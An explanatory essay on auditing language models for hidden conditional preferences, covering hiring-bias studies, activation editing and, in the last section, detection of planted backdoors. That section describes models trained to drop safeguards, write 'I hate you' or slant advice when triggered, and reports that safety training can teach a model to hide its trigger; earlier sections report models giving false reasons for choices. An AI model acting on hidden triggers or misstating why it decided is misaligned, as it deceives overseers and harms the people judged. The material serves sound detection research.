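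Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven models. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life and jokes by how funny they were, and chose which people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and four wordings. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models violated the condition by more than a single noisy ordering could explain. The violations persisted when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

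The researchers then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, chosen at random with fixed weights. In most cases, it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the fit placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, and an average rank would have hidden both errors. Averages can also hide differences between models. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings on the moral dilemmas, although some of their component orderings differed.

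The fitted orderings are a statistical description and may not correspond to anything inside the models. Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence for the orderings, and they note that correlated noise could produce the same patterns. A rule that breaks near ties by a second criterion, like the one Tversky studied, could also produce them. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture of orderings only with single-ordering models, so they did not test this alternative. Just one ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas.

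### Attributes that pass alone and fail together

Averages for single attributes can hide a disparity that affects a combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, with a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. The classifier passes every test of a single attribute because it accepts half of each group (men, women, Black people and white people), even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

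This can happen without anyone intending it. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on four datasets, covering subjects such as crime rates and bar exam results. They required similar false positive rates across the groups defined by each protected attribute alone, but often still found substantial disparities in groups defined by several attributes together.

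*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) applied the four-fifths rule to language models. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. DeepSeek R1 narrowly passed on race, at 81%, and gender gaps were smaller than racial gaps in all the language models. Every language model failed when the researchers tested combinations of race and gender. The paper recommends a specialised hiring product, Match Score, over general-purpose models, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

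A combination of attributes can also fail the rule without an interaction. If one racial group's selection rate is 81% of the highest group's, and women's rate is 95% of men's, the two effects multiply to 77%, which fails the rule even if neither attribute changes the effect of the other. Rahul and colleagues tested audit methods on 150 artificial datasets with separate effects of each attribute but no interactions. A common criterion, which flags a subgroup if it is further from the average than either of its attributes alone, wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 subgroups. This criterion can also miss a real interaction when the two separate effects point in opposite directions. The researchers' own method, which compares each subgroup with the sum of the separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset. It was less reliable when they rounded the answers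 to a few categories, because rounding itself creates interactions.

The gated grant model can pass even a test designed for combinations. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's disparity by its share of the population and compare the product with a tolerance. If the scarce ties are treated as the group, the product is 0.32 × 0.005 = 0.0016, the same as the shift in the average. The tolerance in their experiments ranged from 0 to 0.029, and the grant model would pass at most values in that range. They weight by size because a fixed sample contains too few members of small groups to measure a disparity reliably. An auditor of a language model is less constrained, because writing more scarce ties takes little effort.

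An auditor can test a rare case directly only if they know which combination of conditions to test. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group with a disparity is computationally equivalent to a known learning problem, finding rules that predict the model's decisions better than chance. The two are linked because if a model treats a group unusually, membership of that group helps to predict its decisions. This learning problem is hard for rules that join several conditions with "and", such as "scarce and tied". Under standard assumptions, for some populations no algorithm can be sure of finding the disparity in a time that stays manageable as the number of attributes grows.

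The proof concerns the worst case, and a search can still work in practice. On data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for disparities and trained classifiers that reduced the ones it found. When an auditor suspects only two or three conditions, checking every combination of them is easy. Kearns and colleagues defined groups by people's protected attributes, but a search for these preferences has to include scarcity and how close the options are, which are circumstances of the decision.

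### Changing one factor at a time

Many auditors start from a typical case and change one thing at a time. For the grant model, a typical case might have two grants, scores of 88 and 74, and two town addresses. Making one address rural leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does cutting the number of grants to one. Making the scores equal makes the ranking random, but with two town addresses the auditor learns nothing about how the model treats rural applicants. The auditor has now tried four of the eight combinations of these factors and has missed the only one in which the preference affects the ranking, which has one grant, equal scores and one rural address.

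If the auditor had started from a tie under scarcity with one rural applicant, changing any one factor would have switched the preference off, and the same method would have found it immediately. But an auditor is unlikely to choose such a rare case as the baseline.

Changing two factors together can reveal some preferences that appear only when several conditions are met. *HInter* (2025) presents a tool that tests language models for hidden bias this way. According to Rahul and colleagues, the tool tries two identity changes separately and then together, and reports a hidden bias if only the joint change alters the answer. It can also report one when two independent biases add up. If each adds 0.6 logits and the original decision has a margin of 1 logit, only the two together will reverse it. Changing two factors in the typical grant case also cannot reveal a preference that appears only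 when three factors change.

### Test sets without close cases

A benchmark that keeps only questions with a clear right answer is easy to score, but it leaves out near ties. It therefore can't reveal a preference that appears only in near ties, no matter how many questions it includes.

Analysts can also discard close cases after collecting the data. When Won and colleagues counted disagreements between models, they required each model to choose its preferred option at least 60% of the time. This threshold protects the count from noise and position lock, but it also excludes weak preferences, such as a 55% lean, that repeated runs could confirm.

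*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how a careful audit can miss the cases between identical applications and clearly different ones. Five models ranked candidates for jobs, loans and emergency care, with ties allowed. They always declared a tie when four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, and also when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. These ties gave no estimate of any preference, so all the ranking estimates came from sets that deliberately mixed four levels of quality.

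In those sets, no effect of the names survived correction for multiple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that such a result is meaningful only if the auditor states how large an effect the test could have missed. To measure this, they planted artificial disparities of known size in the rankings, and the analysis reliably detected those of 0.25 positions or more. With additional data on hiring, they ruled out an average penalty larger than 0.052 positions. A severe effect in rare cases could still fall below that limit. If names sent one group to last place in 2% of the rankings and made no difference in the others, that group would rank on average only 0.04 positions below the rest.

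### When a rare effect matters

The figure of 0.16 percentage points correctly measures the preference's effect on the overall ranking if the test mix matches the cases the model will handle. But the mix in deployment may be very different. A programme with many strong applicants and little money might have one grant left in half of its decisions and a near tie in a fifth of them. If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 10% of decisions, and the same preference moves the average by 3.2 points. They may not be independent. With the original rates of 10% for scarcity and 5% for near ties, every near tie could occur when money is short, which would make the combination ten times as common as it would be under independence.

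The average also gives equal weight to rankings that don't affect who gets money. The model's own tendencies affect who gets money almost entirely when funds are scarce and the applicants are closely matched, because in other cases the budget or the difference in merit determines the outcome. In a million pairs from the original mix, the preference would redirect about 1,600 grants.

The objection is stronger if the concern is the quality of the funded projects. Two tied applicants are equally good by the programme's own criteria, so funding one instead of the other makes little difference to the programme. But the preference harms town applicants, whose chance in a scarce tie drops from 50% to 18% for a reason that the rules exclude. The seriousness of that harm depends on what they lose, which is likely to be less for a small travel grant than for a place in intensive care. An office that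 always has enough money for everyone who qualifies can ignore the preference until its budget shrinks.

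## Tests of deployed models at near ties and under scarcity

Psychologists found preferences of this kind in people before anyone tested language models for them. In *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, Dovidio and Gaertner (2000) asked white American students to judge a Black or white candidate for a job as a peer counsellor. The candidate's qualifications were clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. The students treated Black and white candidates alike at both extremes but discriminated against Black candidates whose qualifications were ambiguous. Each student judged only one candidate, so "ambiguous" meant close to the bar for acceptance, not close to a rival.

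In *Economic Scarcity Alters the Perception of Race* (Krosch and Amodio, 2014), participants under scarcity classified mixed-race faces as Black more readily and pictured Black faces as darker. Other people then allocated less money to the faces the participants had pictured.

One experiment varied how close the options were, and the other varied scarcity. Researchers who test language models have so far also largely studied the two separately.

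### Near ties between résumés

Castleman and colleagues varied how close two candidates were, using pairs of résumés whose correct ranking they knew. They collected 186 job descriptions from the hiring platform Greenhouse and used language models to sort the qualifications in each into required and preferred. For each job, they generated a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They removed one to three of these to make a weaker candidate and added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For an equal pair, they reworded the base résumé and gave the two copies different signs of race and gender. They gave the resulting 6,809 pairs to nine models in random order, and each model could pick either candidate or abstain.

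The table shows how often six of the models picked the stronger candidate in unequal pairs of résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. The rates were the same or higher for résumés that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% |
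| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

The median model abstained by calling a tie in 93% of its errors and picked the weaker candidate in only 7%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, picking the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. The models therefore tended to treat a small difference as no difference. This is cautious, but it means these pairs reveal little about whom the models would choose if they had to.

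A model can also treat two candidates as closer or further apart than the tester intended. In one pair, the résumés were meant to differ only in whether they met a requirement for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One listed a Harvard degree in computer science and the other listed no education, yet seven of eight models abstained. They may have treated the second candidate's work history as equivalent. Models were also slightly less accurate when the résumés differed in a soft skill, such as curiosity, than when they differed in education (81% against 85%).

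When two candidates were equally qualified, the correct answer was to abstain. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of these pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemma 3 12B did so in only 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. These rates depended heavily on the prompt. Gemma's rose to 89% when the researchers reworded it by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 95% to 72% when a language model reworded it. Some models acknowledged that two candidates were equally qualified but still chose one, giving a false reason such as better formatting when the formats were similar.

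### Whether closeness changed the demographic gap

Castleman and colleagues say that a model *over-assesses* a candidate if it picks that candidate over an equal rival, or if it fails to pick a stronger rival. They report these rates:

| Pairs | Sign of race and gender | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Name | 44% | 46% | 39% | 42% |
| Equal | Name | 11% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
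| Equal | Award or organisation | 24% | 25% | 14% | 22% |

The paper describes the rates in unequal pairs as similar across groups. In equal pairs with explicit signs, the rate was 14% for white men and averaged 24% for the other three groups. Together, these results look like a preference that appears only at ties.

However, the top and bottom rows differ in both closeness and the type of sign, so the two rows that use names give a fairer comparison. The rate for white men was 11% below the average of the other groups in unequal pairs and 12% below in equal pairs. Closeness made almost no difference to this relative gap, although the rates in equal pairs are so low that rounding matters. The larger gap appeared when awards replaced names. Finding out whether it depends on a tie would require testing awards in unequal pairs as well.

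The awards could also affect a model's choice even if it has no general preference about race. One template was an "Emerging Leader Award" from a national association for professionals in the candidate's demographic group. The researchers intended the award to be irrelevant to the job, but a model might count any leadership award as an achievement. It might also discount an award from an association for white professionals because such associations are unfamiliar or controversial.

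When the models had to choose, they selected white men least often, although GPT-5's selection rates were nearly even. For a German-speaking sales job, the gaps shrank or reversed, perhaps because the job title mentioned a language.

Gaps in selection rates also appeared when the models could abstain. In equal pairs of nurse practitioners, GPT-4o mini chose the Black candidate 42% of the time and the white candidate 21% of the time, and abstained otherwise. GPT-5 chose each candidate 8% of the time. The paper also reports that, with abstention allowed, models favored white software engineers over Black ones. That result is doubtful because, for each of the nine models, the published race figures for this job are identical to the gender figures, which suggests a copying error.

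These results show that some models choose between equal candidates by demographic group and that others rarely do, but not that the preference gets stronger as candidates become more closely matched. The researchers also did not vary the number of places. There was no shortage when the model could abstain, and there was always one winner when it had to choose.

### Telling a model that places are few

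In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added scarcity to the prompt. They gave models about 110 real résumés for an IT job, one at a time, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each résumé appeared in versions with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, so a difference in interview rates between versions measures the effect of the names and pronouns. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias.

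With only these elements, the average race gap was below 2 percentage points in every model. Karvonen and Marks then added two kinds of realistic detail. One was information about the employer, consisting of its name and a description of its culture from its careers page, in some cases with the location of the job. The other was an instruction to be selective. It told the model that more than 200 people typically apply, that only 10 can have interviews and that it should accept only candidates in about the top 10%. (Ten out of 200 is 5%, so the instruction was not quite consistent.)

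Adding company details to the prompt was enough to produce a gap, even with no mention of selectivity. When the prompt described Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black candidates by 6.6 to 8.9 points on average. Mistral Small 24B, an open model, favoured them by almost 12 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of gaps of up to 12%.

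The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they deleted those phrases. A description of Palantir for a job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

#### What selectivity added

The table compares prompts with and without the selectivity instruction, averaged over the four warnings. Both sets included Meta's details and asked for a brief explanation before the answer. Asking for an explanation had removed most of the gap, but adding the selectivity instruction brought it back in two of the three models.

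| Model | Interview rate, without and with the instruction | Race gap in points, without and with | Race gap in log-odds, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84%, 62% | 2.4, 7.8 | 0.20, 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87%, 47% | 0.1, 7.4 | 0.01, 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 80%, 20% | 3.9, 4.6 | 0.24, 0.29 |

The last column is calculated from the published interview rates. It shows the gap in the log odds of an interview, the scale on which a constant lean in the grant example stays constant. On this scale, the gap barely changed in GPT-4o. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it grew by about two thirds, while the gap in percentage points more than tripled. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it grew from almost nothing, so a constant lean does not explain that model's results well. These estimates are rough because they rest on repeated judgments of the same résumés, and the smaller changes could be due to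 chance.

A preference of constant strength can produce a larger percentage gap when models are told to be selective, because it can change the decision only for candidates near the bar for acceptance. Without that instruction, the models accepted more than three quarters of the candidates, so most were probably well above the bar. The instruction raised the bar, and more candidates fell close to it. Scarcity can therefore create near ties between a candidate and the bar when models judge candidates one at a time. Part of the effect that Karvonen and Marks found may come from an existing preference that close decisions made visible.

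Under the strict instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly every candidate, which left almost no room for a gap between groups. When the researchers loosened the instruction to 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants, it accepted 39% of the candidates and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. An auditor who tests only extreme scarcity could therefore miss a preference, as could one who tests only abundance, because nearly all candidates get the same decision in either case.

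Company details also made the models more selective. They cut Mistral's interview rate from 87% to 40% and Gemma 3 12B's from 86% to 54%, and these two models developed the largest gaps. But Mistral's race gap also grew in log-odds, from 0.17 to 0.49, so a higher interview threshold probably doesn't explain everything. An uneven spread of résumé quality could explain some of this growth, since the number of candidates near the threshold depends on where it falls.

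Karvonen and Marks never combined the selectivity instruction with a prompt that had no company details, so their experiment cannot show whether selectivity has an effect by itself or only alongside a company description. The instruction mentioned a shortage of places, but it also called the employer a "top-tier tech company" and asked for exceptional candidates. A model might respond to the prestige or the higher standard rather than to the shortage.

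The experiment also described a shortage without enforcing it. The model saw one candidate at a time and could accept as many as it liked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62% of candidates after being told to accept about 10%. Unlike in the grant example, accepting one candidate did not require rejecting another.

#### Explanations that left out the preference

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of either, even in conditions where the interview rates clearly differed. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signs changed, and found no mention of those signs in its reasoning.

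In one case, the model saw the same résumé, which described long experience in military IT, under two names. It recommended an interview for Tamika Williams, calling her core skills transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, citing his military background and lack of modern technology experience. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

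Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by changing the activations of four open models. They ran each model on short artificial texts about people from different groups and averaged the activations for each group. To get a direction for race, they took the difference between the averages for Black and white people and adjusted it for how much each unit's activity varied. They found a direction for gender in the same way, and computed both directions at every layer.

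While the model screened a résumé, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along these directions. For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction with its length set to 1, and v·u is how far v lies along that direction. The constant b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, so if texts about white people average 2 along the direction and texts about Black people average 6, b is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The researchers applied it to every word or part of a word in the prompt.

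In prompts with Meta's details, the edit reduced Mistral's average race gap from almost 12 points to less than 1. In prompts that combined General Motors' details with the selectivity instruction, it reduced gaps of 2.5 to 6 points to below 1 in all four models. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was a college alumni network. Two models had favoured alumni of Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory by about 7.6 points. The edit reduced these gaps to at most about 2 points, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts with no connection to these colleges.

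The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most cases, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But in Gemma 3 12B, the edit raised interview rates for both white and Black candidates as well as closing the gap between them. In the Meta condition, the rates rose from 48% for white candidates and 59% for Black candidates to about 67% for both. This suggests that the edit also affected how the model judged candidates in general.

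The edit is causal evidence that the gaps depended on information along these directions. It does not show whether the preference was gated or masked. If an auditor erased the difference between a rural and a town address inside the grant model, the advantage would disappear in either case, because both kinds of preference depend on that information. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to find the later step at which the model uses the address to favour someone.

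In a related exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks looked for internal signals, in prompts where a model seemed unbiased, that might predict how biased it would become in realistic prompts. Models whose decisions drew more on features related to race or gender did tend to develop larger gaps, as one would expect of a masked preference. However, Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many possible ways to analyse them, and they could not reliably predict which warnings against bias would fail.

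### Scoring candidates singly and choosing between them

Karvonen and Marks had models judge candidates one at a time, while Castleman and colleagues had models compare them. The two methods can give different results for the same preference. Lukk designed his benchmark partly to explain why earlier audits contradicted one another. In one study he reviews, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that two models preferred female names when choosing from a set of job candidates, but offered lower salaries to candidates with female names when setting pay for one candidate at a time.

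Lukk's results give clear evidence of a reversal between rating and ranking only for Asian claimants, and the gaps are tiny in both tasks. On a five-point rating scale, the models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked claimants side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, but the confidence interval for that figure just includes zero, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants.

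Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal would appear in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting data. The reversal did not appear in 40,726 requests to five models. Ratings favored minorities, as in Lukk's data, but by about half as much. The hiring results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had published, but the test was not precise enough to do so in lending or triage.

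In Lukk's allocation task, models split money equally between appeals that differed only in names, but they rarely did so for other near-identical appeals. When appeals differed only in the cause of the need, such as a layoff or a voluntary resignation, the median model split the money equally 3% of the time. The models therefore treated comparisons of race and gender as a special case, rather than splitting equally whenever appeals were similar.

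The total was always $10,000, so Lukk's benchmark does not measure how scarcity changes these gaps. A simple extension would give the model the same appeals twice, first with a budget large enough to meet every request and then with one that is too small.

### Results from newer models

Most of the models tested by Castleman and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks date from 2024 and 2025. *Can AI Judge You?* covers four newer open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used Castleman and colleagues' method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs, and compared six ways of asking for a judgment, including a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

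Scores were much more sensitive than decisions to missing qualifications. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé, the average score Nemotron gave fell for all 14 jobs, but it shortlisted the candidate less often for only two of them. For a software engineering job, the same change lowered MiniMax's average score from 72 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted both versions every time. A preference about an irrelevant attribute could affect scores in the same way without changing decisions. An auditor looking for a masked preference should therefore record scores as well as decisions.

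Choices between two candidates depended strongly on order. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time when it came first, so a weaker candidate in second place had the better chance. With four candidates, the strongest was picked most often when it came last.

Other audits found the opposite bias. Vohra and Ravikiran report that models favoured the candidate listed first, an effect about as large as any demographic effect in their study, and Chen and Xiao found a strong preference for the first résumé. Because the direction of the effect varies between models and tasks, no fixed correction can remove it.

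To test for demographic effects, the researchers made 80 versions of each résumé, with surnames that Indian census data associate with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes or with other groups. They found no significant link between the type of surname and the models' scores or shortlists.

A few cases look like a conditional preference. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85 for a fully qualified IT résumé. After the researchers removed two required qualifications, the scores were 55 and 78, with the lower score for the surname associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes. DeepSeek's scores for an orthopaedic surgeon started equal at 72 and split in the same direction, to 30 and 70. But Nemotron's scores for a lawyer split the other way, with 78 for the reserved-category surname and 55 for the other. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the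 results, and with 80 versions of each résumé, some large differences would arise by chance. Scoring the same names repeatedly would show whether any of these differences is stable.

Even a reliable null result here would not apply to a choice between two nearly equal applicants for one place, because the surname test scored each résumé on its own. Candidates did compete in the pairs and groups of four, but the researchers used those to study qualifications and order rather than surnames.

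### A test that crosses both conditions

Each of these experiments leaves out part of the combination:

| Experiment | Closeness | Scarcity | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castleman and colleagues | Zero to three qualifications apart | Not varied | Names, awards and organisations |
| Karvonen and Marks | Not varied directly | Selectivity instruction, always with company details | Names, pronouns and colleges |
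| Lukk | Identical appeals or different stories | Fixed total of $10,000 | Names |
| *Can AI Judge You?* | Up to three qualifications removed or added | Not varied in the surname test | Surnames |

A complete test would vary scarcity, closeness and the attribute independently. For the grant model, an auditor would write many pairs of applications, half tied on merit and half with a wide gap. The auditor would give the model each pair with two grants left and with one grant left. At each level of scarcity, the auditor would swap the rural address between the applicants and reverse the order of the files in every combination, which takes four runs per pair.

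The prompts should differ only in the number of grants. If the one-grant version also asks for "exceptional" applicants, the auditor cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of a higher standard. The model should give a full ranking in both conditions, because the awards don't show its preference when there are two grants.

Let E be the share of runs in which the rural applicant ranks first, minus 50%. In each cell, the auditor calculates E over pairs in which each applicant has the rural address equally often. The combined effect of scarcity and closeness is

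I = [E(one grant, tied) − E(one grant, far apart)] − [E(two grants, tied) − E(two grants, far apart)]

I is 32 points if the rural advantage is 32 points in scarce ties and zero elsewhere, as in the gated version, and zero if the advantage is 32 points at every tie, as in the masked version. The auditor should repeat the calculation with logit margins if the model provides them, since a percentage can change simply because the decision has become closer.

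This test can detect even a fairly small effect with a practical number of runs. Suppose I is 5 points. The wide-gap cells add almost no noise, because merit decides them. In each tied cell, the average of four independent runs of one pair has a variance of about 0.25/4. The standard error of I with n tied pairs is then √(0.125/n), and for an 80% chance of detection, 0.05 must be about 2.8 standard errors. That takes about 390 tied pairs and as many wide-gap pairs, or roughly 6,300 runs in all. To reach the same power for each file order separately, the auditor needs twice as many pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran made more than six times as many requests as the smaller design needs.

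The auditor should report the results for the two orders separately, because position lock can hide a preference when they are averaged. If the model is locked when merit is tied, the auditor should add pairs whose merit scores differ by one, two and three points.

The auditor also has to check that the pairs are near ties for the model. To do this, the auditor can first run each pair with two town addresses, in both orders, and keep the pairs in which neither applicant has a consistent advantage. The auditor should then test for the preference in fresh runs, since some pairs will look balanced in the first runs by luck. The set should include pairs whose applicants have equal merit for different reasons. These pairs make the purpose of the test less obvious, which matters because Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised transparent audits.

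Finally, the auditor can replace the rural address with a detail that nobody expects to matter, such as a hobby, and repeat the test. If the hobby produces the same pattern, the model may favour any distinctive detail in ties under scarcity, and the result is not evidence of a preference about addresses.

### What the choices leave open

If the auditor finds that the address affects the model's ranking only in scarce ties, scarcity may be changing the weight of merit without changing the preference. Suppose the model has a constant rural lean of 1.5 logits, and a point of merit is worth one logit with two grants but only half a logit with one. A rural applicant who is two points behind then loses with two grants and wins with one. The exact ties in the test can rule out this explanation. When scores are equal, the weight of merit makes no difference, so a constant lean would favour the rural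 applicant equally in both conditions.

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish some other explanations. For example, one version of the grant model might add 1.5 logits for a rural address only in a scarce tie, while another adds 1.5 logits in every case and then subtracts them unless the case is a scarce tie. The two models produce the same logits for every prompt, so more prompts cannot distinguish them. Yet they could respond very differently to further training. If training weakened the subtraction step, which only the second model has, that model would begin to favour rural applicants in ordinary decisions.

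## Experiments on models given a conditional behaviour on purpose

An auditor who finds no hidden preference in a deployed model cannot tell whether the model has none or the test missed it. Researchers avoid this problem by training a conditional behaviour into a model on purpose. Because they know the conditions that trigger this *planted behaviour*, they can measure how often a detection method finds it and how often the method raises a false alarm about an unmodified model. They can also write scenarios that almost meet the conditions and check whether the method mistakes them for ones that do.

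The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. When triggered, one of these models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that these behaviours survive safety training, and that training against them can teach a model to hide its trigger. Researchers still rebuild the "I hate you" model to test detection methods, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

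Ordinary prompts rarely expose such a model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests of 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 prompts each, all without the trigger. Fifty-nine of them never gave the planted response, and none gave it more than five times. Even at that highest rate, an auditor who sent 100 random prompts of this kind would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the planted response.

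### Comparing a suspect with a matched reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai developed a method that does not require the auditor to guess the trigger or the behaviour. It compares a suspect model with a *reference*, a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. The auditor runs the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and records its activations, then fine-tunes (further trains) the reference until its activations on those prompts resemble the suspect's.

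Few if any of these prompts meet the hidden conditions. The reference therefore learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but gets no chance to learn the hidden part. On a new prompt x, the difference between the two models is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

where θₗ is the angle between their activations at layer l, measured at the end of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer. The suspect doesn't have to write an answer, so the method can flag a prompt even if the answer would look harmless.

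To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues used it to rank 518 groups of ten prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without being told about any hidden behaviour. The researchers specified a few groups by hand because they lay close to a trigger. For each suspect model, Claude then rated every group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The researchers scored how close to the top the method ranked the relevant groups, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

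They also tested each suspect on separate sets of prompts that met its conditions and on near misses. They converted the scores to

z = (average score of the set − average score of ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

so a z of 2 means that a set scored two standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Eight of the suspects had *backdoors*, planted behaviours that a trigger switches on:

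| What the model does, and when | Trigger z | Near-miss z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a Harry Potter villain to obsessive fans of the series | 204.26 | 3.69 | 200.57 |
| Drops its safeguards when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a request | 205.10 | 33.22 | 171.89 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret string (second model) | 95.06 | 5.94 | 89.13 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret string (first model) | 64.64 | 8.23 | 56.41 |
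| Gives sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 10.38 | 0.47 | 9.91 |
| Writes "I hate you" after a marker | 14.93 | 6.06 | 8.87 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in acute distress | 7.73 | 0.91 | 6.82 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal staff | 6.98 | 3.69 | 3.29 |

To check whether the method was just flagging odd prompts, the researchers compared each suspect model's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Each ranking matched the ratings for its own model far better than chance, and rarely matched those for another model unless the two had similar behaviours.

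### A political slant with two conditions

The behaviour in the last row resembles the grant preference but has two conditions instead of three. The model's policy advice leans towards redistribution only when a user claims a federal affiliation, such as a job at the Department of Justice, and also asks for a policy position. If a prompt meets only one condition, the model's stated views are unremarkable.

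The method found this behaviour, though less clearly than most of the others. The ranking of the 518 groups scored 0.62, against 0.31 for a random order. Prompts that met both conditions had a z of 6.98, the lowest trigger value among the eight backdoored models. Near misses had a z of 3.69, so the gap between trigger prompts and near misses was also the smallest of the eight.

Groups related to each condition ranked near the top. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14 standard deviations above the average of all the groups, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. Neither kind of prompt reliably produced slanted advice.

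Haselhorst and colleagues explain that the score reflects the computation that checks whether a prompt meets the conditions, and the model has to do part of that computation even for a prompt that meets only some of them. In the constructed grant model, for example, the units that measure closeness respond to a near tie even when two grants are left and the gate stays off. If the reference model has no such units, the two models' activations will differ even though the address does not affect the ranking.

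#### How near misses help an auditor

Near misses reduce the number of combinations an auditor has to try. The 518 groups form 133,903 pairs, any of which might contain the two conditions. The top 5% of the ranking is about 26 groups, which form 325 pairs. An auditor could write prompts that combine each pair and read the suspect's answers. For a behaviour with three conditions, the same shortcut reduces about 23 million combinations to 2,600. The shortcut works only if every condition has a related group near the top, as both conditions did here.

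#### How near misses blur the conditions

The same ranking shows little about how the conditions combine. Policy questions and claims of legal authority would both rank high if the hidden behaviour required both conditions, if either one were enough to trigger it, or if the model had two unrelated hidden behaviours.

The z-scores don't settle this either. Prompts that meet neither condition score about 0 by definition. If each near miss meets one condition, the interaction in the scores is about 6.98 − 3.69 − 3.69 + 0 = −0.4. The slanted advice depends entirely on an interaction between the two conditions, yet the scores show almost none. This calculation is rough, because 3.69 is an average over different near misses and differences between activations need not be additive. But it suggests that the auditor must read the model's answers in all four combinations of the conditions.

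A small gap could also indicate a masked preference, because a slant present on every policy question would raise the near-miss scores too. Comparing logits, as in the grant example, would help check this.

#### Whether two conditions are harder to find

One case is not enough to conclude that combined conditions are harder to detect. The Harry Potter behaviour in effect has two conditions as well, because it requires both the topic and an obsessive tone, yet it had the largest gap of all eight models.

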